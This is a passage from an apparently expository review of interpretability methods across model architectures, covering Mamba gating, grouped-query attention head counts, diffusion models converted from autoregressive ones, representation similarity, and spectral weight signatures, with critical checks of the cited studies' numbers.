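*State-space models* such as Mamba have no attention pattern to inspect. They carry a fixed-size state from token to token. In simplified form, one number in that state follows

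sₜ = exp(−aΔₜ) sₜ₋₁ + Δₜ bₜ xₜ

where xₜ is the input at token t and a is a learned constant. The model computes Δₜ and bₜ from the input. Δₜ acts as a gate. With a = 1, a Δ of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, while a Δ of 3 keeps 5% and mostly overwrites it. A patch at one token therefore alters every later state, and its influence fades at a rate that depends on the text.

Ali and colleagues unrolled this recurrence to recover something like an attention pattern. An earlier token's influence is what it added to the state, multiplied by the fraction of the state retained at each later token. If 90% is retained at each of ten later tokens, about 35% remains. Like attribution graphs, this method shows what information moved but not why a gate opened.

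*Masked diffusion models* affect the choice of metric and corrupted prompt. These models start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, using text on both sides, so there may be no single next token whose logit a researcher can measure. Masking a token is also a poor way to corrupt the prompt, because masks are part of the model's normal input.

### Grouped-query attention and the meaning of "one head"

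*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that grouped-query attention makes circuits easier to find. The study compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. It removed attention heads one after another, starting with those whose removal did the most damage, until each model had lost 80% of its performance on a task.

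| Model | Indirect object identification | Copying a repeated sequence | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen circuits look far more concentrated, and they do not spread out steadily as the models get larger. (For facts in the smallest Qwen model, the paper also reports eight removals, which contradicts the table.) But the two families' numbers measure different things. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so one removal disables six query heads, half of the layer's total.

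Counting query heads changes some of the comparisons. On indirect object identification, Pythia-1.4B needs two query heads and Qwen2.5-1.5B needs six. On copying, six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could disable up to 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The Qwen model is clearly more concentrated only on facts, with six query heads compared with 50 in Pythia-1.4B.

It is also unclear whether these are task circuits. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same head in layer 0 scored highest for both facts and indirect object identification. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks belong to the same group in layer 0. A component that the model needs for almost every task would give the same result. Removing random heads from middle layers did no harm, but that control does not distinguish specialised heads from generally necessary ones. Li and Subramani's specificity test would be more informative.

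Venkatesh also found that the most important heads in Qwen stayed the same for easy and harder facts, while those in Pythia changed. Venkatesh suggests that monitors built on the stable circuits would be more reliable. But if a stable head is just a general bottleneck, its activity would reveal little about any particular fault.

The two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, and the fact prompts had a different format for each. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without grouping.

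### Matching circuits between transformer families

In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) compared circuits more directly. They trained transcoders on nine GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, built graphs of how the transcoder features influence each other, and grouped related features into clusters. A neural network then predicted which clusters belonged to the circuit, so the search could skip the rest.

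The method ran on models with up to 70 billion parameters. On modular addition, the circuit for GPT-2 Small had 341 edges and preserved 97% of the model's accuracy, while the circuit for Llama-70B had 8,923 edges and preserved 82%. ACDC ran out of memory on Pythia-1.4B in these tests. That limit must depend partly on the implementation or the task, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC on a Pythia model of the same size.

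To compare two models, Uddin and colleagues matched features whose activations were correlated, then divided the number of edges the two circuits share by the number that appear in either. They call the result a transfer coefficient.

| Models compared | Modular addition | Factual questions | Resolving pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
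| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The table shows a plausible pattern, with circuits most alike within a family and arithmetic circuits more alike than language circuits, but its values do not fit the formula. The modular-addition circuits for the two Llama models have 3,412 and 8,923 edges. Even if every edge of the smaller circuit appeared in the larger one, the coefficient would be 3,412/8,923, or 0.38, but the table gives 0.82. For factual questions the maximum is 0.53, and the table gives 0.74. The researchers may have merged edges before comparing them, but the published description does not include this step.

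The network that guides the search adds to the uncertainty because it was trained on circuits from small models and on human labels, so it may favour familiar structures in larger models. The graphs add to it too because they leave out attention, which is central to working out what a pronoun refers to. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge this omission and caution against claims of universal circuits. All three model families are ordinary transformers, so the study compares families more than architectures.

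### Circuits in Mamba

Researchers began applying methods developed for transformers to Mamba in 2024. Sharma and colleagues located factual associations in its middle layers, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted edge attribution patching to study indirect object identification. The methods ran on Mamba, and Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, asked whether a common inference from them also holds, namely that the units with the strongest probe signal perform the computation.

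One study examined how Mamba handles boundary tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. Transformers tend to give the first token a disproportionate share of attention. In Mamba, the gate Δ opens unusually wide on boundary tokens. The researchers selected units whose gates respond to the start marker but not to the other kinds of token they tested, such as newlines and punctuation. They then ablated these units and measured how much worse the model predicted the next eight tokens, compared with ablating the same number of random units.

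In Mamba-1, every channel (one coordinate of the layer's hidden vector) has its own gate, and the inference held. In the 130-million-parameter model, ablating the selected channels raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than ablating random ones. Each extra nat divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7. The effect was the same on a second collection of text. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.13 nats on one collection and 1.64 on the other.

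The inference failed in Mamba-2, which groups channels into heads so that the channels in each head share a gate. A second set of heads, chosen by overall activation, shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first set, yet ablating it did at least as much damage. Other heads responded to boundary tokens much as the selected heads did but did not have the same causal effects. Changing the gate value that the probe reads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the output of the same heads changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

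Without the selected heads, Mamba-2 went from finding a hidden fact in a long text 30 times out of 30 to never finding it, and removing the selected channels in Mamba-1 had the same effect. In Trott's terms, the functional finding carried over from Mamba-1 to Mamba-2, but the claim to have found the only responsible parts did not. Jiang and Zhang suggest that the difference arises because a shared gate forces each head to handle several kinds of token. Part of it may come from the size of the units, since the larger Mamba-1 model has 5,120 channels per layer and its Mamba-2 counterpart has 80 heads.

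In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a different substitute for attention heads. They weighted each token's hidden state by the unrolled attention pattern and summed the results to get one vector per layer. They call the parts of this vector that vary most across texts "delta-sensitive". They took layer 20 of Mamba-130M to be a bottleneck because a separate measure, the entropy of how the layer uses its parameters, spiked there.

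The repair multiplied delta-sensitive activations in such layers by 5 or by 2, depending on how much the model relied on them. In Mamba-130M, this raised accuracy on a long-text retrieval test from 84% to 92%. Across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, the average improvement was 8.27%. These results are better than those of most steering experiments described earlier, though the repair improved general performance and did not correct a specific fault.

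The evidence that Mohan and colleagues located something narrow is weaker. In Mamba-130M, 668 of the 768 candidates, most of the layer, counted as delta-sensitive. They also removed knowledge-related activations from Mamba and from a transformer. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose in Mamba on all nine types of fact, by between 46% and 475%, but fell in the transformer on seven of the nine. They take this as a sign that Mamba stores facts in relatively few overlapping places, though large damage would be unsurprising if the removed part was most of the layer.

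### Turning an autoregressive model into a diffusion model

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) avoids some of the problems of comparing unrelated models. It studies two diffusion models that developers made by training autoregressive models further: Dream, from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA, from LLaMA-2-7B. Each started from its parent's weights and has the same size and tokeniser.

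For the diffusion models, the clean and corrupted prompts had the same masks and schedule for filling them in, and differed only in the visible text that determined the answer. The researchers scored edges with EAP-IG, combined the scores across the filling-in steps, and kept the top 1,000 edges in each model. They used only examples that both models in a pair had answered correctly.

Two tasks, indirect object identification and completing a date range with a later year, need only the preceding text. The other two also depend on later constraints. In Countdown, the model has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and in infilling it has to supply a missing phrase in the middle of a passage. To check this division, Kong and colleagues measured how much a diffusion model's uncertainty about a token falls when the model is also given the text that follows.

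To summarise where a circuit lies, they computed its centre of gravity:

centre = Σ l × A(l) / Σ A(l)

where A(l) is the total attribution in layer l. A circuit with three units of attribution in layer 4 and one in layer 20 has its centre at layer 8.

| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Centre in parent | Centre in diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen/Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
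| Indirect object | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Larger year | Qwen/Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Larger year | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen/Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen/Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

The shift towards early layers on Countdown and infilling is large in both pairs, and it persisted across resampled prompts and circuit sizes from 50 to 1,000 edges. Edge overlap shows no such consistent pattern. In the Qwen pair, infilling kept slightly more of the parent's edges than indirect object identification did, about 370 of 1,000 compared with 320.

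Ablation supports part of the interpretation. Removing the edges that Qwen and Dream share for indirect object identification cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random unshared edges left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, removing the early-layer parts hurt performance more than removing random or late-layer ones.

Only about a fifth of the Countdown examples were solved by both models, so the result describes their successes and might not apply to their errors. It also doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion, because the developers changed the objective, the data and the generation procedure together. Kong and colleagues limit their conclusion to these four tasks and two pairs. Even so, a developer doing triage on a converted model cannot assume that a circuit traced before the conversion is still in the same place.

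### Do representations converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that separately trained models come to represent the world in the same way, and that the similarity grows as models get larger and see more data. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which models learn the same algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also become alike.

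Recurring attention patterns and circuits, such as induction heads, support the weak form. The case for the strong form rests mainly on similarity scores such as CKA. Barez and colleagues call those results fragile, citing two critical 2026 papers, one by Gröger and colleagues and one by Koepke and colleagues. When Gröger's team compared the scores with those from shuffled data, much of the apparent convergence disappeared. Barez and colleagues also cite studies, including 2025 work by Harrasse and colleagues, in which differences in architecture, data or the course of training tend to lead to different representations.

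In a small experiment, an independent researcher computed corrected CKA scores for six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 texts. The correction matters with this many texts because, by the formula given earlier, unrelated random vectors with 2,048 dimensions would have an uncorrected CKA of about 0.17. The two Llama 3.2 models had an average corrected score of 0.61 over pairs of layers. Four pairings across the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families averaged between 0.05 and 0.11, and none of their layer pairs scored above about 0.22. None of 500 random shuffles produced scores as high as the actual ones, so the similarity between families is real but weak.

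The high score within the Llama family also needs careful interpretation. The closest match, 0.91, was between the two models' first layers, where little computation has taken place. A shared tokeniser and similar embeddings probably explain this match.

The same researcher tested whether the similarity is useful by fitting a linear map on general text to translate activations from one model into the other's space, then applying a classifier trained on only one of the two models. Within the Llama family, a classifier for sports news reached 97%, almost as good as one trained directly on the second model. Between Gemma and Qwen, the corresponding figure was 71%, and a sentiment classifier did no better than chance. The test covered only one pair of families, and the models were small, so it does not refute a hypothesis about scale, but it does suggest that a developer who changes to a different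 model family should train new probes.

Trott found that previous-token heads developed more similarly in pairs of larger models than in pairs of smaller ones, which hints at convergence. But the largest of those models had 410 million parameters, and similar timing does not imply similar representations.

### Middle layers and entropy in different architectures

Activation measurements need less adaptation than circuit methods, so comparisons can cover more architectures. Skean and colleagues used every layer of several models to produce text embeddings (vectors that represent whole passages) and tested them on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. Some middle layer nearly always outperformed the last one, by an average of 2% to 16%. This was true of Pythia, Mamba and BERT (a transformer that reads text in both directions). A developer who measures only the last layer may miss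 the most informative one.

The entropy curves differed between architectures. In Pythia, the entropy of the tokens within a prompt fell sharply in the middle layers, and more sharply in larger models. BERT's stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which the model sees only earlier text. Results from image models give this explanation some support. Four models that do not predict patches in sequence became steadily more accurate towards the last layer, while an autoregressive one had both the entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers.

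Mamba does not fit this explanation well. It is also autoregressive, and its middle layers also perform best, but its dip is less pronounced. The middle layers can therefore be the most useful without a pronounced dip.

The study links its measurements to performance in one model, Pythia-410M, mainly through distance correlation. This statistic runs from 0 to 1, so a high value shows that entropy and performance are related, but not whether high entropy goes with better or worse performance. Setting an alarm based on entropy requires knowing that direction.

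### Signatures computed from weights

Another way to compare models is to ignore activations and measure the weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, take each weight matrix W and compute the n eigenvalues of WᵀW. They then estimate how quickly the largest ones fall off, using the top half (k = n/2):

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ_cut)

The sum runs over the k largest eigenvalues, and λ_cut is the next largest. For eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1, k is 2 and λ_cut is 2, so α is 1 + 2/(ln 4 + ln 2), or 1.96. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant or rotating its inputs or outputs leaves α unchanged. Computing α requires no text, so two developers can compare results without agreeing on a dataset.

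A model's signature is the table of α values for seven types of matrix at every layer. To compare two models, the researchers rank each model's layers by α for each type of matrix, then correlate the two models' rankings. The formula for α works on any matrix, but this comparison assumes standard transformer layers that can be paired one to one. Mamba does not meet this assumption because it has no query, key or value matrices.

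The signature is good at identifying a model's ancestry. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, which was further trained from Llama-3.1, have almost the same spectrum, with α near 2.85, while Llama-2's is clearly different. They tested the approach on up to 499 models and also used it to predict a model's benchmark scores by averaging those of its nearest neighbours.

The signature's stability under further training limits its use for finding faults, because a fault that arises during that training will probably not change it much. A developer could use the signature to check which base model a checkpoint came from, and so which earlier probes or transcoders might still apply.

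### Thresholds and signs

Jiang and Zhang chose a threshold in advance and applied it to seven Mamba models, counting a unit as responding to a token class if its gate input rose by more than 0.5. In Mamba-1, the share of units that responded only to the start marker grew from 19.4% in the smallest model to 29.4% in the largest. In Mamba-2, it stayed between 4.9% and 8.2% and did not grow steadily with model size. A diagnostic with a 15% cutoff would therefore have flagged every Mamba-1 model and no Mamba-2 model, whether or not anything was wrong with them. For Pythia, they had to define the property differently, by attention to the first token.

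The same study predicted a negative correlation between how often a unit's gate opens wide and how long its state survives. The correlation was −0.44 in the two larger Mamba-2 models and −0.28 in the smallest, but between −0.02 and 0.20 in Mamba-1. Four measures of the same boundary-token effect also picked out largely different units. Their overlap with the probe's selection was 0.07 to 0.15. Chance would give about 0.05, and the study had predicted more than 0.4 for at least three of the measures.

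A metric can change in opposite directions even in two models adapted from the same base. Skean and colleagues compared Llama3-8B with two versions that other researchers had adapted to produce text embeddings. Both versions improved by becoming less sensitive to small changes in the input, such as swapped letters, but prompt entropy rose in one and fell in the other.

Further training can also change the scale of a measurement. Kong and colleagues applied the logit lens to the most important components of each circuit and measured how far the top token's score exceeded the others. On the larger-year task, the gap was 3.107 in Qwen and 0.085 in Dream, a diffusion model made by training Qwen further. A cutoff of 1 for calling a component "specialised" would work for Qwen but be useless for Dream.

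Mohan and colleagues handled this by transferring only the procedure. They looked for the bottleneck layer again in each state-space model and retuned the strength of the intervention. The equivalent for an alarm is to express each measurement in standard deviations from healthy runs of the same model, as Wang did. This corrects for differences in level and scale but does not show whether a rise or a fall is bad. To learn that, a developer has to damage copies of the new model in known ways and see how the measurement changes.
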